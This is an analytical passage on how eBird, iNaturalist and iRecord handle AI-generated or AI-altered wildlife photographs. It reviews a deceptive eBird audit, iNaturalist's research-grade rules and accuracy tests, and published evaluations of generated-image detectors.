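Identifiers can apply better tests than the geomodel. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, one user described being suspicious of any morel reported in October, unless it belonged to one of the two species that fruit then. The same user checks whether the habitat in the background suits the organism, and whether the account's other records put the observer somewhere else at the time. A forger has to make several details agree to pass these checks. However, the user starts investigating when something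 seems wrong, and a generated image of a moth, dated to the right month and placed in the forger's own garden, gives no cause for suspicion. Another participant in the same discussion had seen several people identify the organisms in blatantly stolen photographs before anyone questioned where the pictures came from.

GBIF's automatic flags are even cruder. They mark records with impossible or future dates, coordinates of exactly zero, or coordinates that don't match the stated country. GBIF normally keeps flagged records, but researchers can exclude them from a download. These checks are good at catching typing errors and data transfer faults, but they would catch a generated image only if the uploader also made an obvious mistake with the date or place.

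A record on Brazil's national biodiversity portal shows a typical error that such checks can find. SiBBr's *Occurrence record* concerns a Crimson-crested Woodpecker that an eBird user reported in May 2014. The record was submitted with Maranhão as its state, but the portal lists it under neighbouring Piauí. The locality is the Rio Parnaíba, the river between the two states, so a small error in the position could explain the difference without any fakery.

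### An audit with invented birds

In 2017, Henry Streby of the University of Toledo in Ohio and three colleagues tested eBird's checks by reporting birds they had made up. They published the results as a preprint in August 2026. The three colleagues remain anonymous because they fear retaliation.

The team opened 196 accounts under invented names, four for each US state except Hawaii. They gave each account a history of 50 to 100 common species so that its owner wouldn't look new to birdwatching. They then submitted four to six ordinary checklists from each account without visiting the sites. To write each one, they found a recent checklist by an apparently real user near the state's largest city, reported about three-quarters of its species, and matched details such as its duration and distance.

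The team also used each account to submit one checklist with a single bird just outside its expected range or season. One was a Fox Sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on 9 May, where the filter flagged the species after the first week of May. When the app prompted for an explanation, the team entered one of four stock phrases, such as "Saw Clearly".

In total they submitted 19,491 invented observations on 1,188 checklists. The final analysis included 19,295 expected observations, all of which eBird accepted, and 93 unexpected ones. Of the unexpected observations, 27 (29%) became public within two months without any question from a reviewer. The other 66 were still not public more than two and a half years later.

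The result for expected birds is solid, and it matters most for generated images. It comes from the Vermont cardinal report, which was repeated 19,295 times, apparently without photographs. Adding a generated picture wouldn't have changed the filter's decision, since the filter doesn't use pictures. It also seems that nobody at eBird noticed 196 new accounts reporting from a few internet addresses.

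Those records probably did little harm. The team copied species from recent local checklists, so most of the birds were likely to be at the sites anyway, and a range map would look the same with or without the records. False records of expected species do more damage where a species has disappeared. Streby and colleagues argue that a filter will keep accepting reports of a lost species until someone lowers the limit, so mistakes could keep it on the map. This follows from how filters work, but the audit didn't measure how often it happens.

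The result for unexpected birds is much weaker. The authors count all 66 missing observations as rejected, although they couldn't tell whether a reviewer had rejected them or never reached them. They also report that 34% of the original 195 unexpected observations received no apparent scrutiny. That is also 66, so it is quite possible that no reviewer looked at any of the missing observations.

The analysis omits the other 102 unexpected observations because the university's ethics board prohibited the use of data gathered after the team had emailed reviewers. Reviewers had apparently asked questions about these records, as eBird recommends. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 14% (27 of 195), if reviewers accepted none of the 102, to 66% (129 of 195), if they accepted all of them. The published rate of 29% leaves out the cases where reviewers asked questions, so it can't be used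 to judge how well the review process works.

The stock phrases also make the 71% failure rate less damning. eBird tells contributors that "seen well" isn't enough, so a reviewer who declined to confirm "Saw Well" was following the rules. The 27 invented records that passed review with so little support are more worrying. A forger with a fluent description and a convincing photograph might succeed more often.

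Streby and colleagues conclude from these numbers that eBird accepts at most 29% of true observations that conflict with its expectations. But they didn't submit any true observations. Someone who really sees an unusual bird may have a photograph, a detailed description or a companion who saw it too, all of which the invented observers lacked. The paper also claims that the database almost entirely reflects eBird's own expectations. A filter can hide a bird that turns up somewhere new, but it can't add one that nobody reported, and within the expected range the pattern of records still depends on what people submit.

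Alexander Lin-Moore, commenting on the preprint page for *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, concluded nearly the opposite, that when the fakes triggered eBird's controls, the controls mostly kept them out. This defence relies on the same 66 records, which reviewers may have ignored, and doesn't address the 19,295 that triggered no controls. Lin-Moore objects more convincingly that the authors could have compared eBird with other data on birds whose ranges are expanding, and that they misdescribe parts of the review process. For example, they write that rejected observations typically disappear from the user's account, but eBird and the Vermont Center for Ecostudies both say that these observations stay there.

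The ethics of the audit are also in dispute. The team argues that deception is standard in audits of websites, and that they were studying a platform, not its reviewers. They entered "X" in place of each count to keep the fakes out of studies of bird numbers, and they deleted everything in January 2020. But the accepted fakes had been public for more than two years by then, and eBird regularly sends its data to GBIF, so some researchers may still have them in old downloads. Volunteers also spent time on invented birds. The team had chosen the account names to test whether eBird treated people differently by sex or race, and Lin-Moore found it extraordinary that they thought this needed no ethics review.

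According to Streby and colleagues, an analyst for the university's ethics board had agreed before the study that it didn't need review, and the board intervened only after complaints from Cornell. In the preprint's first version, they wrote that members of the Cornell Lab and Cornell University accused Streby of unlawful behaviour and research misconduct in 2019, which led to seven years of investigation, arbitration and appeals. This is one side's account, and the comments under the preprint include no official reply from eBird. Replying there, Streby attributed the criticism to people "deeply tied to eBird" and promised to tell the whole story later.

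### Rare birds in deforested parts of Brazil

The audit shows that false records can pass the filters, but not how many people submit them or whether AI has made such submissions more common. Xinming Du, an environmental economist at the National University of Singapore (VoxDev, *Xinming Du*), tried to measure AI's effect in a working paper, *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science*. According to passages of the paper quoted in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, eBird records of rare species in ecologically implausible parts of Brazil rose by about 22% after AI tools spread, while the share of these records that eBird flagged for review fell by 9.7 percentage points.

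One of Du's examples is the Harpy Eagle, a raptor that depends on unbroken lowland rainforest. From 2017 to 2020, eBird had no records of it from municipalities with less than 5% forest cover. Several records then appeared from municipalities in Maranhão and Piauí with less than 2%, and the filters flagged none of them.

Du also counted how often a rare species appeared for the first time in a municipality with little forest. This happened 1,047 times from 2017 to 2020, or 262 times a year, and 1,574 times from 2021 to 2025, or 315 times a year. Du calls this 20% rise in the yearly average a "20 percent annual increase", which could be misread as growth of 20% every year.

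A rise of that size could come from eBird's growth alone. Streby and colleagues quote eBird's figure of roughly 20% average yearly growth in participation. At that rate, participation would have multiplied by about 2.3 in the four and a half years between the midpoints of Du's two periods. If Brazil kept pace with the rest of the world, the number of odd pairings per participant fell by almost half. This comparison is rough, because Brazil may have grown at a different rate and first appearances get harder to find as more pairings are recorded. The 22% estimate is a separate calculation and may allow for growth in ways that the raw count doesn't.

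Generated photographs can't explain much of the rise, which began in 2021, at the start of Du's later period. Even in 2024, Photoshop's generator was failing to produce a convincing picture of a named bird. Generated photographs could still have contributed towards the end of the period.

Several participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* offered more ordinary explanations. An eBird reviewer in Brazil often sees checklists with imprecise locations. Visiting birdwatchers may start a checklist at their hotel and leave it running all day while they drive between forest sites, so eBird places every bird at the hotel. One checklist for the city of Teresópolis had more than 100 species because it covered hikes through several parks. eBird automatically hides a travelling checklist only when it exceeds 50 miles (80 km). A Harpy Eagle seen in forest could therefore appear on the public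 map in a deforested town many kilometres away.

Another participant suggested that eBird had gained many casual users in Brazil after the pandemic. In their experience, most highly doubtful eBird records come from confused beginners, and the great majority have no photograph, an unidentifiable one or one that shows a different species. The participant thought AI might still be involved if beginners were trusting an app or a chatbot to name what they had seen, in which case AI would be causing false records without anyone generating a picture.

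The fall in flagging isn't evidence of generated photographs either, because the filter doesn't check photographs. A filter that covers a large region will accept a forest species in a cleared municipality if the species is common enough elsewhere in that region. Re-running the filters could also distort the comparison over time, because a record from 2017 has been through more filter updates than one from 2025 and has had more chances to be flagged. Whether this affects Du's figure depends on how the study counted flags.

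These alternatives are plausible, but the critics haven't tested them, and Du's results don't test for generated images either. Poor mapping, for instance, explains why rare birds appear in deforested towns, but it explains an increase only if poorly mapped checklists became more common. Checking the records could settle much of this. Researchers could count how many of the 1,574 later pairings have photographs, then look for signs of generation in those photographs. They could also look at the rest of each checklist. If a Harpy Eagle in a cleared municipality appears alongside 80 other rainforest birds, the observer was almost certainly in a forest and the location is wrong.

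## Community identification, flags and editing rules

iNaturalist has no filter that holds back an unlikely record, so other users have to notice the problem. They can disagree with the name, or they can object to the photograph itself. The label that sends a record to researchers depends mainly on the name.

### How a record becomes research grade

A record needs a date, a place and at least one photograph or sound of a wild organism. It then carries the label "Needs ID" until users agree on a name or vote it down to casual grade, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*. They normally have to agree on a species, but a genus is enough if they also vote that the evidence can't support anything more precise.

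iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* explains how the software applies the two-thirds threshold. It gives each proposed name a score, which is the number of identifications that support the name divided by the total of those that support it and those that contradict it. Two out of two is enough, and so is three out of four. Two out of three isn't, because it equals two-thirds exactly. A vaguer identification, such as "beetle", counts against a species only if the person explicitly rejects that species.

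iNaturalist's *How do Identifications Work?* follows a record of a ladybird through this process. The contributor called it a three-banded ladybird, and three other users called it a seven-spotted ladybird. After two of them had done so, the score for the seven-spotted ladybird was two out of three. The third raised it to three out of four, and the record became research grade under a name the contributor hadn't chosen.

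The contributor's own identification counted in that total like anyone else's. It delayed research grade for the ladybird, but it usually helps a record get there sooner. If a contributor uploads a picture with a species name and one other person agrees, the score is two out of two and the record becomes research grade. A contributor who began with "insect" can reach the same result by accepting the other person's suggestion.

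This is still the rule, although iNaturalist tightened a related one on 2 October 2025. Until then, a record could be research grade under a subspecies that only one person had suggested, as long as others agreed on the species. Now the name displayed on the record must be the one the community supports. According to a post in the forum discussion *Unexpected Research-Grade to Casual Behavior?* (2025), older records keep their status until someone adds something to them, such as a vote or a new identification.

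In an early post about the quality of identifications, iNaturalist called its research-grade threshold "pretty naive". iNaturalist considered using people's track records to make the threshold more rigorous, but worried that this might turn identification into a game or leave users wondering why one record had qualified and another hadn't.

A forger could use a second account to agree with their own identification, without needing an outsider. iNaturalist prohibits intentionally false identifications, but that rule can help only after someone connects the two accounts.

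### What the accuracy experiments measured

iNaturalist has repeatedly tested how often its records have the right name. For each experiment it draws a random sample of records and looks for users qualified to check them. To qualify, a user must have been the first to suggest the right name for that kind of organism at least three times, with others agreeing later. iNaturalist at first ignored where users had gained this experience, then required it to come from the same continent, and later from the same country. These validators identify the organisms again, and iNaturalist compares their answers with the existing names.

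| Experiment | Records sampled | Research-grade records judged correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2024 | 1,000 | 95% |
| February 2024 | 1,000 | 97% |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | 95% |
| May 2024 | 10,000 | 95% |
| December 2025 | 10,000 | 91% |

The samples also included records that weren't research grade; in the first experiment, 534 of the 1,000 records were research grade. iNaturalist (2024) reported that more than 2,750 validators took part in March. After the May experiment, *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (iNaturalist, 2024) gave the combined number of research-grade records assessed as 12,464.

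The fall to 91% doesn't mean that names had become less accurate. Validators found only 76 research-grade records with wrong or overly precise names. About 450 others counted as "uncertain" because no qualified validator had settled them in time. iNaturalist had contacted about 1,000 fewer people than before, which may explain the larger backlog. The results appear in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, on the same iNaturalist blog page as loarie (2026).

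Mallards, monarch butterflies and other easily identified species make up much of the database and raise its average accuracy, which obscures lower accuracy for some other groups. For rare North American insects, the combined experiments gave an accuracy of 76%, with a wide margin of error (64% to 85%) because the sample contained only 74 records. In the March 2024 experiment, accuracy for common European fungi was 81%. In the forum discussion *Accuracy Experiment*, users who looked through a sixth experiment, from early 2026, again found the lowest accuracy among species with 100 or fewer observations.

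Some participants objected that validators could see the identifications others had already given. iNaturalist agreed that this might hide some disagreement, but said that an average of four validators had checked each record and that they had disagreed on only 1.2% of records in the second experiment. It argued that a blind test would matter more for measuring validators' skill than for measuring the accuracy of the records. That argument is reasonable if the validators are as competent as iNaturalist assumes, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about copying, since validators who copy each other will also rarely disagree.

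None of these experiments tested whether the photographs were real. In the first, iNaturalist even left out records that users had voted down as showing no evidence of an organism.

Adding a question about authenticity wouldn't help much. iNaturalist has about two images per record, so a sample of 10,000 records contains around 20,000 images. By July 2026, users had marked 2.3 images per million as suspected AI. At that rate, the sample would contain about 0.05 such images. Even if the true rate were 100 times higher, the sample would contain about five, and the validators would still have to recognise them.

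A better test would measure how identifiers respond to known fakes. A participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* proposed that staff, or users working with them, upload a limited number of generated images from designated test accounts. They could then count how many fakes users flagged and how many became research grade. To avoid repeating the trouble with the invented birds on eBird, they would have to keep the test records out of the weekly export to GBIF and tell the volunteers afterwards.

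### How likely a fake is to pass

Without such a test, any estimate has to rely on assumed numbers. Suppose each outside identifier has a probability *d* of noticing that a picture is fake and reporting it. If *n* identifiers judge the picture independently, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. The contributor doesn't count towards *n*, since a forger won't report the forgery.

If *d*, the chance that one identifier catches a fake, is 0.2, a fake has an 80% chance of getting past one identifier. With two who judge independently, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the second identifier copies the first, the chance stays at 80%.

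The table also includes a third case, in which half the fakes are too good for anyone to recognise and each identifier has a 40% chance of noticing any of the others, so the average chance is still 20%. All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *d*.

| Outside identifiers | Everyone judges independently | Everyone copies the first | Half the fakes are unrecognisable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
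| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% | 50% |

More identifiers help a great deal in the first case, but in the last, a tenth identifier adds almost nothing because the remaining fakes are the ones nobody can recognise. Requiring three agreements instead of two would therefore help less than the simple formula predicts, and it would make the process harder for everyone who submits a genuine photograph.

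In practice, *n* is often small. One participant in the March 2024 experiment wrote that research-grade records often have only two precise identifications and that people seldom check them again. If the contributor made one of the two, *n* is 1.

Identifiers also may not judge independently. According to the user who proposed the controlled test, many of them confirm familiar species from iNaturalist's identification page without opening the full record, and many rely on names that others have already given. This is an experienced user's impression rather than a measurement. Working this way is sensible when there are many records of a common species, but a second agreement then adds little information about the name and almost none about the photograph.

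Contributors can be just as quick to agree. Commenting on the first accuracy experiment, one user guessed that 80% to 90% of wrong research-grade species names arise when somebody suggests a name and the contributor, who couldn't identify the organism, accepts it. Another replied that contributors often recognise a species once somebody prompts them. Both surely happen, and the score is the same in either case.

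The formula also assumes that identifiers look only at the picture, but they can check the date, the habitat and the contributor's other records too, as one user does in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*.

The contributor's other records are probably the strongest of these checks. Suppose someone uploads 20 fakes and one identifier looks at each, with a 20% chance of noticing that it is fake. All 20 would pass only about 1% of the time, and an identifier who notices one may check the rest of the account. If the chance of noticing each fake is only 2%, all 20 would pass about two times in three. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that the community is more likely to catch a careless person who uploads many fakes than a careful one who uploads a single fake.

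Another user in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* suggested looking for accounts that suddenly switch from the usual mix of good and bad photographs to perfect ones. This would catch some people, but not those who ask for blurry pictures, which Gemini could already produce in the jumping spider experiment.

For a surprising record, researchers can also wait for somebody else to find the organism. The user who checks dates and habitats had seen surprising records from respected people, apparently confirmed by DNA sequencing, that turned out to be mistaken because someone had posted the wrong sequence. The user now stays undecided until somebody independently repeats the finding. Waiting helps against fakes as well as mistakes, but it is impractical for ordinary records, since nobody will organise a second visit to confirm a common bird such as a robin in a garden.

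### Species classifiers as advisers

In January 2026, iNaturalist's species classifier could suggest 112,613 species and other groups. Contributors use it, and so do identifiers, sometimes only to avoid typing a long Latin name.

In *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a user described asking ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a plant that didn't exist but was based on a real one. The picture was meant to fool the model behind iNaturalist's suggestions, and the model confidently placed the plant in the mint family. The user found this disturbing and imagined a network of bots filling the site with similar pictures.

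Others were less surprised. One participant explained that the classifier always tries to offer a list of names for any image. It often names the right species for a field sketch, but it has no category for drawings or generated images. Another asked what test the picture was supposed to have passed, a fair question because the classifier was never meant to check whether a picture is real.

One person who replied thought the picture was recognisable as a stinging nettle, which isn't in the mint family, and noticed that some leaves in the background had the wrong structure. A botanist saw that the plant mixed two different leaf arrangements. Both already knew the picture was generated. Another participant wondered whether anyone who didn't know would have marked it as a nettle, and expected that the odd focus along the leaf edges would have raised suspicion. The example provides little evidence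 about research grade, because a suggestion of a plant family is too broad to qualify.

The largest recent test of a classifier on volunteers' photographs comes from iRecord, a British recording platform. Skinner and Hutchinson's *Image recognition in iRecord* describes an evaluation of a classifier from Naturalis, the Dutch natural history museum, on more than 6.2 million images of almost 18,000 species, all from records accepted before January 2026. The classifier's first suggestion matched the accepted species for 83% of the images, and one of its first three matched for 89%.

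The classifier's accuracy varied widely between groups. Its first suggestion was right for 92% of moth images but only 14% of moss images and 10% of liverwort images. Weighting every moth species equally, regardless of how many photographs it had, lowered the figure for moths to 80%. For mayflies, caddisflies and stoneflies, the classifier got 80% of adults right and 40% of juveniles. iRecord sends accepted photographs to Naturalis every year for training, so some of the test images may have been in the classifier's training data, which would inflate these scores.

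A human verifier had accepted the name attached to every image in the evaluation. The result is therefore useful for identifying the moth in a photograph, but the evaluation did not test whether the moth was real. A classifier should easily name a good generated image of a common species, because the image reproduces that species' typical features, so high confidence is not evidence that the picture is real.

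iRecord treats its classifier as an adviser. It doesn't use it to verify records, but it plans to show verifiers whether the classifier agrees with the contributor's choice, alongside warnings about species that are out of range or out of season. This could help them spot wrong names. It could also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. If a contributor took the name from the classifier in the first place, the classifier's later agreement is the same opinion counted twice. Since March 2025, the iRecord app has logged what the classifier suggested and what the contributor chose, so iRecord could warn verifiers when this happens.

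The same problem affects iNaturalist's two-person threshold. If the contributor accepts the app's suggestion and another user agrees because they trust the name already on the record, the record becomes research grade even though only the app's model independently identified the organism. That model doesn't check whether photographs are genuine.

### Flags, votes and tags

Since October 2025, iNaturalist has had two separate ways for identifiers to object to a picture they suspect is fake. Proposing a different name doesn't express that suspicion, because the existing name may be right for the organism in the picture.

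On the iNaturalist website, users can flag a photograph or sound as "Artificially Generated Content" if it is wholly or mostly generated. iNaturalist then replaces the file with a placeholder, and every record that uses it becomes casual grade. If someone has edited a real photograph or recording too much, users can vote in the Data Quality Assessment that the evidence doesn't accurately depict the organism or scene. This also makes the record casual grade, but the file stays visible, and other users can vote the other way.

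Either route keeps the record out of GBIF, but the difference matters more to people who learn from the pictures. In 2024, a user pointed out that iNaturalist's photo pages for each species included images from casual records by default. If they still do, an AI-altered sparrow photo could remain on the species' page after users have voted it down, and beginners could wrongly learn from it that the species has a stripe.

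iNaturalist asks people to assume good intentions and to explain the problem politely. A contributor who thinks a flag is wrong can comment on it or write to staff. iNaturalist may suspend accounts that post generated content, usually after a warning, but sooner if the activity is clearly malicious or on a large scale.

eBird leaves the decision to curators and reviewers, who can apply one of two tags. "Over-edited" is for real media with too much processing. The photograph or recording stays public and searchable, and the tag warns people that it is less reliable as scientific evidence. "Artificial" is for media that are fully or substantially generated, or so heavily edited that they no longer reliably show the bird or its surroundings. eBird removes these from public view, so that only the contributor and Cornell Lab staff can still see them.

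Ordinary eBird users can't apply the tags, but they can report a picture through a form. eBird also plans to let them flag pictures directly. This should produce fewer mistaken accusations than iNaturalist's system, where anyone can flag a photo of a strange-looking isopod, but it depends on a small group to look after the whole Macaulay Library.

The tags also apply to the media, not the sighting. On iNaturalist, a record loses research grade when it loses its only evidence, but an eBird sighting doesn't need a photograph. If someone makes up a cardinal sighting in Vermont and adds a generated picture, a curator can hide the picture, but the sighting may stay on the map. Unless the bird is rare, a reviewer would have to question the sighting separately.

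This separation is better for honest contributors. Someone who really saw a sparrow but ruined the photograph with an AI tool can keep the sighting on eBird, whereas on iNaturalist the whole record becomes "casual" until the contributor replaces the file and users withdraw their votes.

eBird takes no further action over a single offence if the contributor corrects it. Several "Artificial" tags, or a refusal to fix the problem, can lead to restrictions, and eBird may hide all of an account's checklists and media from the public. That is a serious penalty for someone who has kept their records there for 20 years. It is no great threat to a person who opened an account yesterday in order to upload a fake.

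These rules probably help most with contributors who didn't know they were doing anything wrong. They can learn from a polite message, and they often still have the original photograph. This matters because touched-up photographs are likely a bigger source of AI images than invented records.

### Where the platforms draw the line

Both platforms accept cropping, ordinary corrections to colour and brightness, and pictures that combine several exposures. Both prefer a blurry original to a sharper image with invented detail. They differ most on noise reduction and on how they treat upscaled photographs.

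| Type of media | iNaturalist | eBird |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly generated image | Flag hides it; record becomes casual | "Artificial"; hidden from the public |
| AI upscaling | Not allowed; a vote makes the record casual | Not allowed; "Over-edited", but still public |
| AI noise reduction in a photograph | Allowed | Allowed only at very low levels that add no detail |
| Noise reduction in a sound recording | Allows filters that isolate a sound | Not allowed; "Over-edited" |
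| Object removed or added by AI | Not allowed; a vote makes the record casual | Not allowed; "Artificial" if the picture is no longer reliable |

iNaturalist lists AI noise reduction as acceptable without specifying an amount. Users can still vote against a photograph if the result is clearly inaccurate, but a contributor who reads only the list might think that any setting is fine. eBird's rule is harder to follow, because a slider in an editing app doesn't say when it has started to invent feathers. It is still the better rule, since the name of a tool tells an identifier very little about how much of the picture it has changed.

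AI upscaling has harsher consequences for a record on iNaturalist than on eBird. If a contributor enlarges a photograph of a common finch with AI, iNaturalist users can vote the record down to casual, which keeps it out of GBIF. eBird would tag the photograph and keep it public. eBird's approach loses less data for a range map, because the finch was there, but anyone measuring its feathers from the photograph would have to notice the tag to know that AI had altered the image.

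iNaturalist's rule also treats similar changes differently depending on where they happen. A contributor may not use an app to add detail to a distant bird, but a phone may usually do so automatically. This is fair to the contributor, but it doesn't make the added detail any more real. eBird's policy makes no exception for phones and applies the same standard to every editing tool.

Some files fit none of the categories well. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a user asked what to do when a watermark shows that someone used Google's AI, but not whether they used it to edit a photograph or generate an image. The person who had set up iNaturalist's flag replied that it was meant for anything that "basically didn't start out as real photo of an organism". This definition is clear but hard to apply, because identifiers usually can't see what a picture started out as. Participants suggested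 voting in a one-off case and flagging when an account shows a pattern, because a flag gives curators and the contributor a place to discuss it. They would also consider how severe the edit is and how rare the species is, and ask the contributor what happened.

If a record has one real picture and one generated picture, eBird would hide the generated one and keep the real one. On iNaturalist, a flag on either picture makes the whole record "casual", even though the real picture might have been enough evidence by itself.

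Users also disagree about photographs in which the animal appears on a plain white background. Biologists have long photographed specimens against white to show their features more clearly, and iNaturalist lets contributors place an organism in a white container but not replace the background afterwards. One participant thought replacing it should be acceptable, even with AI, because the software removes information without inventing any. Another regretted losing the plant an insect had been sitting on and any clue to its size. The second participant has the stronger case, because habitat and background are among the few things that can expose a fake of a common species, and a forger could avoid getting them wrong by leaving them out.

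The lizards with suspicious stripes are harder still, because the identifier who noticed them is sure that the photographs show lizards but doesn't trust the stripes enough to name a species. Voting the evidence inaccurate would make the records casual and discard what they do reliably show. So the identifier usually names only the genus, or just "lizards", votes that the identification can't be improved, and leaves a comment explaining why. When the genus is clear and others agree, the record can still become research grade without a species name.

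## Software that tries to recognise generated images

The platforms' rules on AI media work only if somebody notices that an upload breaks them. eBird leaves that to curators and reviewers, iNaturalist leaves it to its users, and neither policy mentions software that scans uploads. Existing software can search for copies of a picture, statistical traces of an image generator, or a hidden mark that the generator added.

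### Finding copies

A reverse image search looks for copies across the web. A platform can search its own archive for copies using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar for similar pictures. In a simple version, software shrinks a photograph to 64 grey squares and writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. It then counts the positions where two codes differ. Shrinking or slightly brightening a stolen photograph should change only a few of the 64 digits, whereas the codes of two unrelated photographs will typically differ in about half. The software lists likely copies but does not assess how a picture was made.

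Perceptual hashes require little enough computation to be used on large collections. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, used them, along with web addresses, to remove duplicates while assembling about a million smartphone photographs. iNaturalist could use these hashes to compare each new upload with every earlier one. At present, as a participant in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* pointed out, people usually run a reverse image search only after something else about the record has made them suspicious.

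A person would still have to look at each match, because birdwatchers may post their own photograph on both iNaturalist and eBird, or upload several nearly identical frames of the same heron.

Hash matching can't detect a newly generated image, but it could sometimes help with an AI-altered one, since edits often leave the scene's layout unchanged. If someone uploaded the "better" version of the Epaulet Oriole, its hash might well match the real photograph already in the Macaulay Library. But most contributors who improve a photograph upload only the improved version.

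### What a detector computes

A generated-image detector analyses the pixels of a single image, without comparing it to an original, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that a generator made the image. The operator picks a threshold and treats every image that scores above it as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more genuine photographs.

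The twelve detectors that von Stryk and Keuper tested score images in several ways. Some look for regular patterns that generators leave when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size. Others use a large general-purpose vision model to turn the image into a list of numbers, then apply a simple classifier trained on such lists. A third method rebuilds the image with a generator and measures the difference, on the theory that a generator can reproduce generated images more accurately than photographs. None of these methods involves checking an animal's anatomy, so a detector might catch an anatomically perfect fake but miss a damselfly with too many legs.

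Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC describes the ranking across all thresholds, so a platform can't tell from a good AUC how many honest contributors it would accuse at the threshold it has to choose.

### New generators, compressed files and real phones

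*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced the most encouraging results. The organisers collected 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators. They gave the teams training images from 20 open-source generators and kept most of the best generators, including Google's Nano Banana, for the later rounds. They also damaged half of the test images with one to five successive changes, such as blur or compression.

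The winning detector had an AUC of 0.997 on undamaged images and 0.972 on damaged ones. Another team's detector scored almost as high on undamaged images, at 0.995, but only 0.834 on damaged ones. The winners added their own training images from commercial generators, including a close relative of Nano Banana, so their result is good evidence of what a large, up-to-date training set can achieve but weaker evidence of how well a detector would work on generators that nobody has seen yet.

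Ordinary compression defeats many older detectors. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector called C2P-CLIP scored 76% on JPEG files saved at the highest quality, 55% at quality 90 and 52% at quality 75. An image at quality 90 still looks fine to most people, so a contributor may not know that a messaging app has compressed their photograph.

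Detectors also go out of date. Von Stryk and Keuper ran their twelve detectors on part of the competition's data, using the weights that the original researchers had published. Most had achieved an AUC above 0.9 in their own papers. On the newer images, the best reached 0.624 and five did worse than guessing. With the threshold set so that 1% of genuine images were wrongly marked as fake, no detector caught more than 3.8% of the fakes.

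The same study then tested the detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs, and they wrongly flagged between 17% and 91% of them. These rates look worse than they are because they come from a threshold no sensible platform would choose. At that threshold, each detector misses fakes and wrongly flags real images equally often on the competition data, so a detector that barely beats guessing flags nearly half of the real images in that data. The more useful finding is that the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the data used to set the threshold. One detector flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs with a threshold set on older fakes and 39% with one set on newer fakes.

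The phones in that study were also old. Of the 935,399 photographs in the cleaned collection, only 212 were known to come from a model released in 2021 or later, so the results don't cover a Pixel 10's generative zoom or a recent Galaxy. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, offers limited evidence about newer phones. It compared iPhone 13 mini photographs of the same scenes in good and poor light. One detector's accuracy dropped by 50% in poor light, when the phone merges and enhances frames automatically. This is relevant to records of moths and owls, which are usually photographed in poor light.

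Newer methods have much higher reported accuracy. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents a detector that averaged 97% accuracy over seven collections after training on images from a single generator. It scored at least 95% on pictures gathered from the web, while most of the other detectors tested scored between 46% and 75%.

It is sensible to wait for an independent test before relying on a developer's accuracy figure, because detectors can do much worse on images circulating online. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly as supposed evidence of some event, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detector they trained, PE-518, averaged 95% on eight existing collections but scored 61% on the new one, where guessing would give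 50%. *Déjà VAE* (2026) likewise found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform on images in circulation.

The ten image-only detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. It also caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten image-only detectors had missed. Combining the two kinds can therefore catch more fakes, but it also adds false alarms.

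This advantage may be smaller for pictures of wildlife. Kimi, a general-purpose model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the grounds that the real sign had survived the fire. A picture of a moth in somebody's garden can't be checked against the news in this way. A platform could give the model the date and place of each picture, which might help it catch a blackbird reported in Brazil, but eBird's filter can already do that.

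The 24 systems that Yu and colleagues tested don't include the winning competition detector, so the best current detector may do better than these figures suggest. Their genuine photographs came mostly from credited news and archive sources, and such photographs tend to be sharper than the average iNaturalist upload. Nobody appears to have published a test of any detector on the blurred, cropped and badly lit pictures of wild animals and plants that contributors submit.

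### Photographs that AI has partly changed

AI-altered images matter more to the platforms than wholly generated ones, and detectors are worse at recognising them. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), several detectors performed close to chance on photographs that AI had only partly redrawn. They had performed much better in their original papers, where they were typically tested on wholly generated images.

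Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 edited images, each paired with the original photograph. A system passed only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 pairs, most of the systems accepted both. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, reportedly to show that a fire hazard had been cleared, and no system got both versions right. The vehicles were much larger than the food that vanished from the Grasshopper Sparrow's bill.

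Training a detector on edited photographs helps, though perhaps by teaching it to recognise a particular editor rather than editing in general. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on photographs that Nano Banana had edited following written instructions. No existing detector had an AUC above 0.58. After training on these edits, three specialised detectors reached 0.987 or more, but their AUCs fell to between 0.41 and 0.70 when a different editor had altered the same photographs.

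This happens because such editors regenerate the whole picture, as Gemini did with the oriole. The trained detectors had mostly learned to recognise the trace that Nano Banana leaves across the picture, and they still detected it after the researchers undid the edit. The team's own model, a small language model that can process images, caught edits that left no visible evidence almost as often as it caught other edits (59% against 60%).

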